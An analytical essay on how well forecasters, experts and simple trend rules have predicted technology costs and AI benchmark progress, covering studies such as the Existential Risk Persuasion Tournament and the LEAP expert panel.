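The researchers began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize. They chose which to drop by looking at each technology's full record, including the years they went on to forecast. Suppose a technology got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten. A forecaster who extended the trend at the halfway point would have been badly wrong. But the average change over the full 20 years is about zero, so the researchers would have dropped the technology and left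 those bad forecasts out of their results.

They say they applied the filter because they wanted to study technologies that are improving. They also repeated the analysis many times, removing a random half of the technologies each time, and the results hardly changed. That check cannot detect this bias, because every technology in it had already passed the filter.

Nagy and colleagues took every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, without filtering for success. They argue that with many datasets any biases should be random. This is reasonable for measurement errors, but people rarely keep recording the price of a product that has failed, and adding more successful products to a dataset does not correct for the missing failures.

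The sample is also narrow, since 39 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies are chemicals or metals. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so it ends just before the oil crisis raised the price of the raw material for many plastics. Only transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing fell in price by more than 12% a year. These five are the nearest comparisons for AI, but they are too few to show how often very fast trends break.

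According to Way and colleagues, the vast majority of technologies have shown no lasting fall in cost, and only a small group improves exponentially. Coal, for example, costs about what it did in 1890, after inflation. A forecaster asked about an arbitrary technology should therefore start by assuming no change, and extend a trend only if there is good evidence that the technology belongs to the improving group.

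Base rates remain useful even when a forecaster extrapolates a trend. Farmer and Lafond's error ranges are base rates for a reference class of earlier extrapolations. They show how far those forecasts missed at each horizon, so a forecaster can use them to take an outside view without assuming that nothing will change.

### When extrapolation has beaten experts

Extrapolation has done best where a technology already had a long record of steady improvement measured in a fixed unit, such as dollars per watt. New technologies have no such record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) notes that experts have been poor at forecasting the costs of new technologies but can reliably judge how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers can use those judgements to find similar past technologies, then project costs from how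 quickly theirs fell. In a test on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

Modularity may help explain why the costs of solar panels and nuclear plants turned out so differently. Factories make millions of identical panels, so a manufacturer can try an improvement and see the result within months. A nuclear plant takes years to build, and engineers adapt each one to its site. For 2030, the models that Meng and colleagues tested forecast lower costs than the experts did for modular technologies and higher costs for less modular ones. Actual costs in 2030 will test the two methods better than the six results for 2019 did.

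The forecaster also has to choose a suitable model. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment for making hydrogen, shows that equally defensible versions of Wright's law can give very different forecasts for a new technology, even with the same rate of learning. One version might assume that manufacturers everywhere learn from each other, and another that each region learns separately. For an established technology, the forecaster has to decide where the trend starts. According to *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026), the cost of launching cargo into space has followed Wright's law closely, but progress sped up around 2010. In the paper's central forecast, the amount of cargo keeps growing as it has since then, and the cost falls from about $3,800 a kilogram to $300 by 2040.

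For the spread of a technology, which must level off eventually, Wagenvoort provides the largest recent test. The thesis covers 120 growth curves, from twelfth-century monasteries to mobile phones. Forecasts made when a technology had reached just 5% of its eventual level were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, in some cases many decades later. The best-fitting curve slows down earlier than a logistic one. If Y is the current level and L the ceiling, the growth rate is

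k × (1 − (Y/L)^(2/3)).

At half the ceiling, growth has dropped to 37% of its initial rate k, compared with 50% on a logistic curve.

Wagenvoort also found that the standard way of fitting S-curves tends to put the ceiling too low, and can do so even when 30% of the curve is already visible. Forecasters who estimate a ceiling from early data will therefore often predict a plateau too early. The test probably makes forecasting look easier than it is, because the dataset includes only technologies that reached at least 80% of their ceiling, and a forecaster cannot know in advance whether a new technology will get that far. Wagenvoort acknowledges a possible bias towards successes.

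The method gives very different results for wind and solar power. Wind power's growth has begun to slow, and the median forecast for 2050 is about 5 petawatt-hours a year, below many of the UN climate panel's scenarios. The median for solar is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, which is roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today and ten times the typical scenario. The 90% range for solar is wide, from 13 to 470, because solar's growth is still so close to exponential that the data barely constrain its ceiling.

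## Forecasts of AI progress made in 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, ran a contest to forecast how quickly AI would improve on four benchmarks. Two were MATH, which his own group had created, and MMLU. The other two tested how well systems recognise what is happening in a video and whether they can still classify images altered to fool them. Forecasters predicted the best score on each benchmark at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

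Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a site where generalist forecasters earn money for accuracy. The table gives their central forecasts for the first deadline.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Only the altered-image benchmark improved more slowly than they expected.

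Forecasters expected steady progress on MATH. The best score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and they predicted 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. These forecasts roughly follow a logistic curve, with the odds of a correct answer close to doubling every year. The best score actually reached 50.3% in less than eleven months, a 14-fold increase in the odds. Over the following year it rose to 69.6%, which multiplied the odds by 2.3. The forecasters' yearly pace was about right for the second year, but they had not allowed for a jump like the one in the first.

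That jump came from a single model, Minerva, whose results Google published on the day the questions resolved. A day earlier, the best score was still about 7%, and a forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Because the result depended so much on one release date, it is not a fair test of a forecasting method.

Still, the forecasters had not expected a score like Minerva's for years. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for the best MATH score in 2026, so they had thought it would probably take more than four years to reach the score Minerva got in 2022. The Hypermind prizes were small, at about $20 per person per question, but Samotsvety's miss suggests that better pay would not have prevented the error.

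Extrapolating MATH scores was hardly possible in 2021, because the benchmark was only a few months old. A forecaster could instead have looked for a base rate in the history of other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a system can predict the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication, which is almost exactly what happened on MATH. One benchmark chosen in hindsight is weak evidence, but a survey of many would have been a reasonable reference class and might have led forecasters to give a much wider range.

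### How machine learning researchers compared

Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters did, and their forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 surprised him. He thought most of his colleagues expected even slower progress, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. So in 2021 the typical machine learning researcher probably would have done worse than the paid generalists. This is only an impression, since no researchers seem to have registered predictions that anyone could check.

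In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. He combined the overall trend with a list of specific improvements, such as better prompting and more mathematical training data, which he thought could plausibly add about 14 points to the MATH score. The score rose by 19 points. He later judged that most of the improvements on his list had happened, but that he had forgotten bigger models usually train on more data. Both results were well within his forecast ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

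The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH this time but badly again on MMLU. In July 2022, their median MMLU forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt, who registered his own forecasts that month, called this too low because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, far outside the Hypermind forecasters' range.

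Steinhardt, an AI researcher, had now beaten one crowd of generalists and roughly tied with another. But he had just seen his earlier expectations fail, and the comparison covered only two benchmarks. He also suspected that experts who register forecasts predict better than those who offer opinions casually.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), generalists and experts answered the same questions about threats to humanity's survival or long-term future from AI, biological threats, climate change and nuclear war. Philip Tetlock's research team advertised for participants in spring 2022 with a post called *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*.

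The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts. (Published accounts disagree about which group had 80 members and which had 89.)

Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined teams debated the questions and forecast again. Each team also wrote a summary of its arguments. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on this process.

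The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030, but not on questions about 2050 or 2100. For the later questions, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict other participants' forecasts and earn more for predicting them well. They also offered prizes for persuasive explanations. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, despite these incentives and four months of discussion, neither side materially changed the other's views on the largest risks.

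Participants debated 59 questions. Many covered several dates, such as 2024, 2030 and 2050, which is presumably why the Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of them had resolved.

### Experts did better on AI and worse on climate technology

Four of the resolved questions were about AI benchmarks or competitions. Three were about benchmarks, including QuALITY, which tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text. The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each question.

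| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Progress in language models drove all four results, so the questions are not independent. If they were, the results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. If that progress counts as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

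The experts were also badly wrong. On the Olympiad question, their forecast of 8.6% had a Brier score of 0.84 (lower is better), compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters' 2.3%. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Metaculus also expected slower progress than occurred. After Minerva's result in 2022, its forecast for an Olympiad gold moved from about ten years away to about seven, but AI reached gold in three years.

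On climate technology both groups expected too much progress, and the experts' forecasts were further off:

| Quantity in 2024 | Domain experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The experts forecast 60 times as much carbon capture as actually occurred, and the superforecasters forecast 32 times as much. Plants worldwide were already capturing about 10,000 tonnes a year in 2022, so a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right.

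On all six questions, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The experts may have done better on AI partly because they understood the technology, but they may also tend to expect a lot from their own fields. Six questions are too few to distinguish these explanations. The energy experts in Meng and colleagues' study expected costs to fall more slowly than they actually did, so experts aren't always optimistic about their own fields.

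Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants. The institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risks.

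### Two rules that individuals could not beat

The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Individual participants, whether superforecasters or experts, did not beat either rule.

Losing to the rules reflects less badly on the forecasters than it sounds, because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On such questions, a person who gives a rare event a probability a few percentage points too high, or slightly misjudges a slow trend, scores slightly worse than the rules each time.

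Some of these personal errors cancel out when many people forecast. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

The institute's explanation for the rules' success does not fit the AI questions, because AI benchmarks did not move slowly and the surprising events did happen. How well the rules do on AI depends heavily on the measure. Two rough examples, which do not use the institute's own scoring, illustrate this.

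The first is the MATH score in June 2023, as forecast in July 2022. The second is the cost of the largest AI training run. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* quotes the teams' notes on this cost. One team wrote that it had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another, citing a note by AI Impacts, calculated that it would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024 if spending kept growing as rapidly as it had up to 2018.

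| | Best MATH score, June 2023 | Largest training run, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | $10 million |
| Trend | 95% | $200 billion |
| Actual or best estimate | 70% | $60 million |

The trend for MATH is a logistic curve through the scores of August 2021 and June 2022. It projected a jump like Minerva's every year, so it overshot in 2023, and the no-change rule was somewhat closer. In 2024, the year in the XPT question, the actual score was above the experts' median forecast of 80%, so the curve's forecast of close to 100% was much better than the no-change forecast of 50%.

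For training costs, the no-change rule gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of six, and the trend line gave one that was too high by a factor of more than 3,000. Costs had fallen below the trend line well before the tournament. One team pointed out that to stay on trend, the largest experiment of 2021 would have had to cost at least $200 million, while GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. A sensible forecaster would have noticed this gap and started a new trend line from the actual cost, instead of mechanically extending the line fitted to the old data.

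Neither rule was reliable for AI in this period. The trend rule needs a longer record of past results than the MATH benchmark had, and the no-change rule gets steadily less accurate the further ahead the forecast is.

### Did superforecasters assume the status quo?

The teams' written arguments give some idea of how participants reached their forecasts. The summaries often combine the views of superforecasters and experts, so it's hard to tell who argued what, but the forecasts are available separately for each group.

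One question was about how much less computation better algorithms would need to match AlexNet, a famous image classifier from 2012. The reduction had reached a factor of 44 by May 2019, and participants had to forecast the factor for the end of 2024 and 2030. One team extended the trend with the same arithmetic a modeller would use. A 44-fold gain in seven years is equivalent to 8.7-fold in four years and 222-fold in ten, so starting from 44 in 2020, the team got 382 for 2024 and 9,768 for 2030.

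Another team doubted that the fast pace could last, noting that such rates "usually revert to the mean". This team applied base-rate reasoning to growth rates rather than levels, but even it thought the technology was young enough for the pace to continue. A third team wrote that "Base rate thinking does not help much with this question" and considered stagnation about as plausible as further exponential growth.

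Some forecasts were low because of how the question would resolve. OpenAI kept the table of efficiency records, which had few entries and rarely changed. A forecaster who expected nobody to update the table would have given a low answer whatever they thought about algorithmic progress.

Hadshar calculates the growth rates implied by each group's low and high forecasts for 2024 and 2030. These rates can be compared with the past rate of about 72% a year, which is equivalent to a 44-fold gain in seven years.

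| | Implied growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| Past pace | 72% |
| Experts | 41% to 70% |
| Superforecasters | 23% to 58% |

Both groups expected growth to continue but slow down, and the superforecasters expected a bigger slowdown than the experts did. Both groups' predictions were much closer to a damped trend than to a no-change forecast.

Assumptions about the status quo were more obvious in the forecasts of training costs. One team said its main disagreement was between people who modestly multiplied the cost of current projects and people who expected spending to grow fast until it reached the limits of company budgets or the size of the economy. The team's median was in line with the first group's approach. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that a developer could already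 have spent $60 million on a training run in 2023.

The groups differed less about what would happen after that. The superforecasters' predictions implied that spending would grow by 6% to 11% a year until 2050, and the experts' implied 6% to 20%. Epoch AI, extrapolating from past data, used a range of 34% to 91%. Growth at Epoch's rates could not last until 2050, so the comparison is unfair to the participants over the whole period, but growth of 6% to 20% would still have been a very sudden slowdown.

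The experts initially forecast much higher training costs than the superforecasters did. After the two groups talked, the experts lowered their forecasts a lot, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. The debate mostly moved forecasts on this question in the wrong direction.

Many of the arguments for low spending were inside-view arguments that didn't rely on base rates. Participants pointed to cost-cutting at Google and Meta, cheaper chips, and recent DeepMind research suggesting that there wasn't enough text to train much larger models. One team inferred that GPT-4 would probably not be much bigger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from earlier that year. These arguments were fairly well informed and concerned real constraints, but developers kept finding it worthwhile to spend more.

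Participants did use one base rate that counted against fast AI progress, which was the record of past AI predictions. Some teams noted that AI experts and enthusiasts had long predicted too much too soon, and a superforecaster who took part later said that many colleagues saw the latest progress as more of the same hype. That record may well have been a good guide to bold claims about human-level AI, but it is little help in predicting how fast a test score will rise over the next two years. The superforecasters' caution about AI therefore seems to have had several causes, including anchoring on current levels, an expectation that growth would slow, and distrust of AI experts.

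### Other explanations for the gap

The superforecasters may have known less about AI. Their first forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, only a few points above what Minerva had just scored, because many of them had missed the result. The experts had not made this mistake. One superforecaster thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect, until another participant pointed out the field of research on the subject.

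Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The superforecasters raised their forecasts for MATH after hearing about Minerva, but their upper estimates stayed below the experts'. Samotsvety's forecasters followed AI closely and were still surprised in 2022. It is also unclear how much the superforecasters could have learned from the experts, because the discussions were often poor.

Several participants complained about this in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and elsewhere. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls because they found comment threads a bad way to argue about complicated subjects. In one group, only about a third of the members joined the discussion.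 Some answers were absurd, such as a higher chance that something would happen by 2030 than by 2050. According to one comment, 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, compared with 51% of the experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the tournament's superforecasters as having proven track records, but one participant without a forecasting record believed that the organisers had counted them as a superforecaster.

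Low effort would explain generally poor forecasts better than a particular weakness on AI. If the superforecasters had been careless, their other forecasts should have suffered too, but they matched the experts over the full set of questions and did better than them on hydrogen and carbon capture. Careless discussion could still have hurt their AI forecasts more, because they had more to learn about AI.

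The Forecasting Research Institute responded with a smaller, more intensive project, in which 22 generalists and experts who disagreed about AI looked for the questions that would most change their minds. It reports that the worried participants, all of them experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. These participants had been asked to work through their differences and still disagreed this much, so shallow discussion is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement about long-run risk. The project did not repeat the benchmark questions, so it cannot show whether better discussion would have improved those forecasts.

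A more serious problem is that the experts had volunteered for a tournament about threats to humanity. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about advanced AI. Experts who think AI will soon be dangerous usually also think it is improving quickly, so the volunteers probably expected faster progress than colleagues who didn't take part. The institute warns in its paper that the experts who signed up are not representative of their fields.

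The group of AI experts was also small, with only 21 to 23 answering the questions about AI in the survey after the tournament. Hadshar had to add experts from other fields to get a large enough group for the figures on efficiency and spending, and about a third of those experts specialised in neither AI nor existential risk in general.

If the experts did better because of who volunteered, the tournament doesn't show that AI experts in general forecast AI better. Steinhardt's impression of his colleagues in 2021 suggests that a random sample of machine learning researchers might have done no better than the superforecasters. But the volunteers' beliefs about AI were still closer to the truth, and selection cannot explain why the superforecasters' forecasts were so low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters were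 again among the forecasters who most underestimated AI in the 18 months to October 2026.

Generalist crowds don't always underestimate AI progress, however. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of Metaculus tournament questions about AI that compared each result with the crowd's forecast when the question closed. The results were spread evenly across the crowd's ranges, with no sign of bias in either direction. If the crowd had been too cautious, most would have fallen near the top. But the crowd had had time to see new results and correct itself, whereas the XPT participants made their last forecasts in October 2022 and could not change them when GPT-4 came out five months later.

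## Forecasts of AI capabilities made since 2025

The 2022 tournament had just over 20 AI experts, many of whom had joined because they already worried about AI. In June 2025 the same institute began LEAP, a repeated survey of hundreds of experts. The institute's researchers decided whom to invite. Some of LEAP's forecasts for 2030 are already out of date.

### How LEAP works

To choose experts for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the researchers listed the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists and leading economists. The 339 experts who took part include 12 from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. The superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions.

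Each survey has five or six questions. Participants see the latest figure and the exact rules for resolving the question, then give a forecast and their reasons. When forecasting a quantity, they usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters earn $1,000, with extra prizes for accuracy. In the first three surveys, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes per survey and the median expert spent 44.

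Inviting experts does not fully prevent self-selection, because they still choose whether to respond. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18%. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences barely changed the results. However, weighting cannot remove the bias if laboratory staff who answer surveys think differently from colleagues who don't.

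The first LEAP report wrongly presented a 23% figure as the experts' estimate of the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and in the rapid one AI matches or surpasses the best people in most fields. To make the question scorable, LEAP asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The 23% was the experts' average estimate of the share who would choose the rapid scenario.

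The share of a panel that will choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. A forecaster might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. That forecaster would answer 20% for rapid progress while giving it no chance of happening. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points this out and argues that many participants probably also misread the question, which was long and complicated. The LEAP researchers corrected the wording but maintained that their main findings still held. The forecasts below come from questions that don't have this problem.

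In the first three surveys, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed. Where the difference was statistically significant, superforecasters usually expected less progress. Drug discovery was an exception. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median superforecaster predicted that drugs discovered with AI would make up 45% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040, while the median expert predicted 25%.

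### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take an expert hours or days. The easiest quarter are at the level of a strong undergraduate, and the hardest quarter need a specialist. The best score was 19% in April 2025, shortly before LEAP forecasters predicted how high it would go.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
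|---|---|---|---|
| Public's median | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Experts' median | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Actual | 41% | | |

Superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts. Todd reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. The experts' median forecast was far below that even for the end of 2030, and the typical expert gave only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by then.

The experts expected growth to continue but slow down. Their median forecasts imply that the odds of a correct answer would nearly double in the rest of 2025, then rise by a factor of about 1.65 a year until 2027 and 1.35 a year until 2030. The odds actually rose 23-fold in the first nine months of 2026.

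A trend line would have done better by then, though not at first. A logistic curve through the best score of June 2024, about 1%, and the 19% of April 2025 gives 77% for the end of 2025, which is much too high, and 98% for September 2026, which is close. But a forecaster would have needed a lot of confidence to use this curve, because it is fitted to only two points and a score of 1% means that the model solved only a handful of problems.

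Participants used both methods in their written reasons. Some who gave low forecasts thought that the fastest progress was over and that the FrontierMath score, then only 19%, was approaching the flat end of an S-curve. One who gave a high forecast took an outside view, using other benchmarks as a reference class. Scores on MATH had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024, and scores on a graduate-level science test had risen from the mid-30s to above 80%. The participant therefore thought that a FrontierMath score of 70% to 80% or more was plausible by 2028, but even this forecast was too cautious.

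### LiveCodeBench Pro

In late 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast AI scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025.

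Both figures could be right. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, there were only 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 53% would be eight out of 15, so it probably comes from another model or from a different set of problems, since the benchmark's problems change over time.

Each of the 15 problems is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems. According to the comment, the best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but three between them. GPT-5.2's jump from one problem to five may therefore exaggerate how much AI had improved. Even so, the lower of the two scores matched the experts' forecast for five years later.

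### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for each of seven famous unsolved problems. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, by August 2025, when LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help to solve it. The groups gave similar answers, but individuals disagreed widely. A quarter of the experts put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

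One solution in 25 years is a rate of about 4% a year. The table converts this rate into forecasts using the formula for repeated yearly chances, and compares them with the experts' medians. It also includes the forecasts of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run LEAP and explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

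| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of 4% a year, for a solution by anyone | 9% | 19% | 46% |
| Experts' median | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The experts' first two medians are almost identical to the base rate. This may be a coincidence, because many who gave low forecasts cited the one solution in 25 years, while those who gave high forecasts mostly ignored it. Mayland rejected the base rate as too high. He said the problems had been open for about 100 years on average, so counting from the year the prize was announced made solutions look more frequent than they were.

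Mayland gave more weight to a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might have the result within a year and a half. Press reports later suggested that this was the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis's claim was hype, and his forecast for 2030 was twice the superforecasters' median of 20.5%.

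AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 20 months after Hassabis spoke, though the solution came from OpenAI. Todd says formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

Mayland's 2% for 2027 will nevertheless score almost perfectly. The LEAP question resolves only when the Clay institute accepts a solution, and the institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so the earliest possible date is late 2028. The wait for the Poincaré conjecture was more than seven years, and a similar wait would make the 2030 question resolve as no too. Mayland had found the rule and lowered his forecast towards zero because of it, which is good forecasting practice. But scores on this question will be a poor guide to who foresaw what AI could do.

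In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. The LEAP experts were more optimistic, giving a 60% chance by 2040, but their question also counted solutions reached with substantial help from AI.

Knowing mathematics did not necessarily help either. One mathematician on the LEAP panel wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this sort of creative work "at all". Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, gave a Millennium Prize solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a milder version of the same mistake, a January 2026 prediction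 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The forecaster decided within months that it was wrong, though checking it was less clear-cut than expected.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the progress. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### Time horizons at 80% success

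In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP asked for predictions of the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The longest at that point was 1.5 hours.

The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4/1.5) = 1.18 doublings. There were 255 days left in the year, so the implied doubling time is 255/1.18 = 216 days, or about seven months. The table lists the other groups' implied doubling times, calculated the same way, alongside METR's faster trends.

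| Forecast | Horizon at end of 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 hours | none |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 8.4 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 5.8 hours | 131 days |
| METR's trend since 2024 | 10.9 hours | 89 days |

The median forecasts of experts and superforecasters both matched an extrapolation of METR's trend since 2019. The medians don't show how individuals reached their forecasts, but neither group as a whole predicted the status quo. Forecasters who expected faster progress differed from these two groups mainly in which part of the record they extended.

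METR fitted these doubling times to the horizon at 50% success, and the 80% horizon may grow at a different rate. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, eight times the 1.5-hour baseline for the 80% horizon. In 2025, the 50% horizon had been four to six times the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon may therefore have been growing more slowly, which would make a seven-month doubling time a more reasonable choice than it seems. But the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain.

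On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast for December. Todd had forecast six hours, close to the trend since 2023, and in October he considered that forecast on track.

Respondents to the same survey forecast when AI would manage eight-hour software tasks at 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2037 from the public. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question, whereas the experts had expected faster progress in 2022 and on most of the early LEAP questions where the groups differed.

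The experts' two answers don't fit a single trend. With a doubling time of seven months, a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach eight hours by about September 2027. Reaching eight hours in 2030, as the experts predicted, would mean 29 to 39 months per doubling, depending on when in 2030 it happened. The superforecasters' answers imply 10 to 20 months per doubling after 2026. Both groups expected growth to slow, but the experts expected a much sharper slowdown. The comparison is rough, because the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

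The superforecasters had also changed their minds more. LEAP asked panellists in summer 2025, and again in this survey, to rate AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20. The superforecasters started lower, so their ratings had more room to rise, and the two groups' averages ended up close together.

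Even an estimate of 2028 may be too late. METR estimated in November 2026 that recent models had a 50% horizon of about a working week. If their 80% horizon is four to eight times shorter, it is already five to ten hours.

### When AI would match superforecasters

In early 2026, LEAP asked its panel, which included superforecasters, when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench.

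In 2024, the best language models were only about as accurate as the median forecast of the general public, according to *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024). They improved steadily after that. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, a score of 0.101. A forecaster could extend this trend to estimate when language models would match the superforecasters' score.

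| Forecaster | When AI would match or beat top human forecasters |
|---|---|
| People extending the trend | 2026 or 2027 |
| Superforecasters' median | 2028 |
| Experts' median | 2030 |
| Public's median | 2033 |
| Outcome | Roughly level by July 2026 |

The first row comes from Alexander (2026), *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which credits "the extending-lines-on-graphs community" with having long predicted these dates. Well-known individuals disagreed far more than the groups did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts a 2025 podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver, one of the best-known generalist forecasters, expected the milestone to take 10 to 15 years. The economist Tyler Cowen correctly expected it to take one or two.

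The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which often need judgement about one-off events. AI had already caught up in May on questions the benchmark generates from data, such as share prices, where looking up past figures helps a lot.

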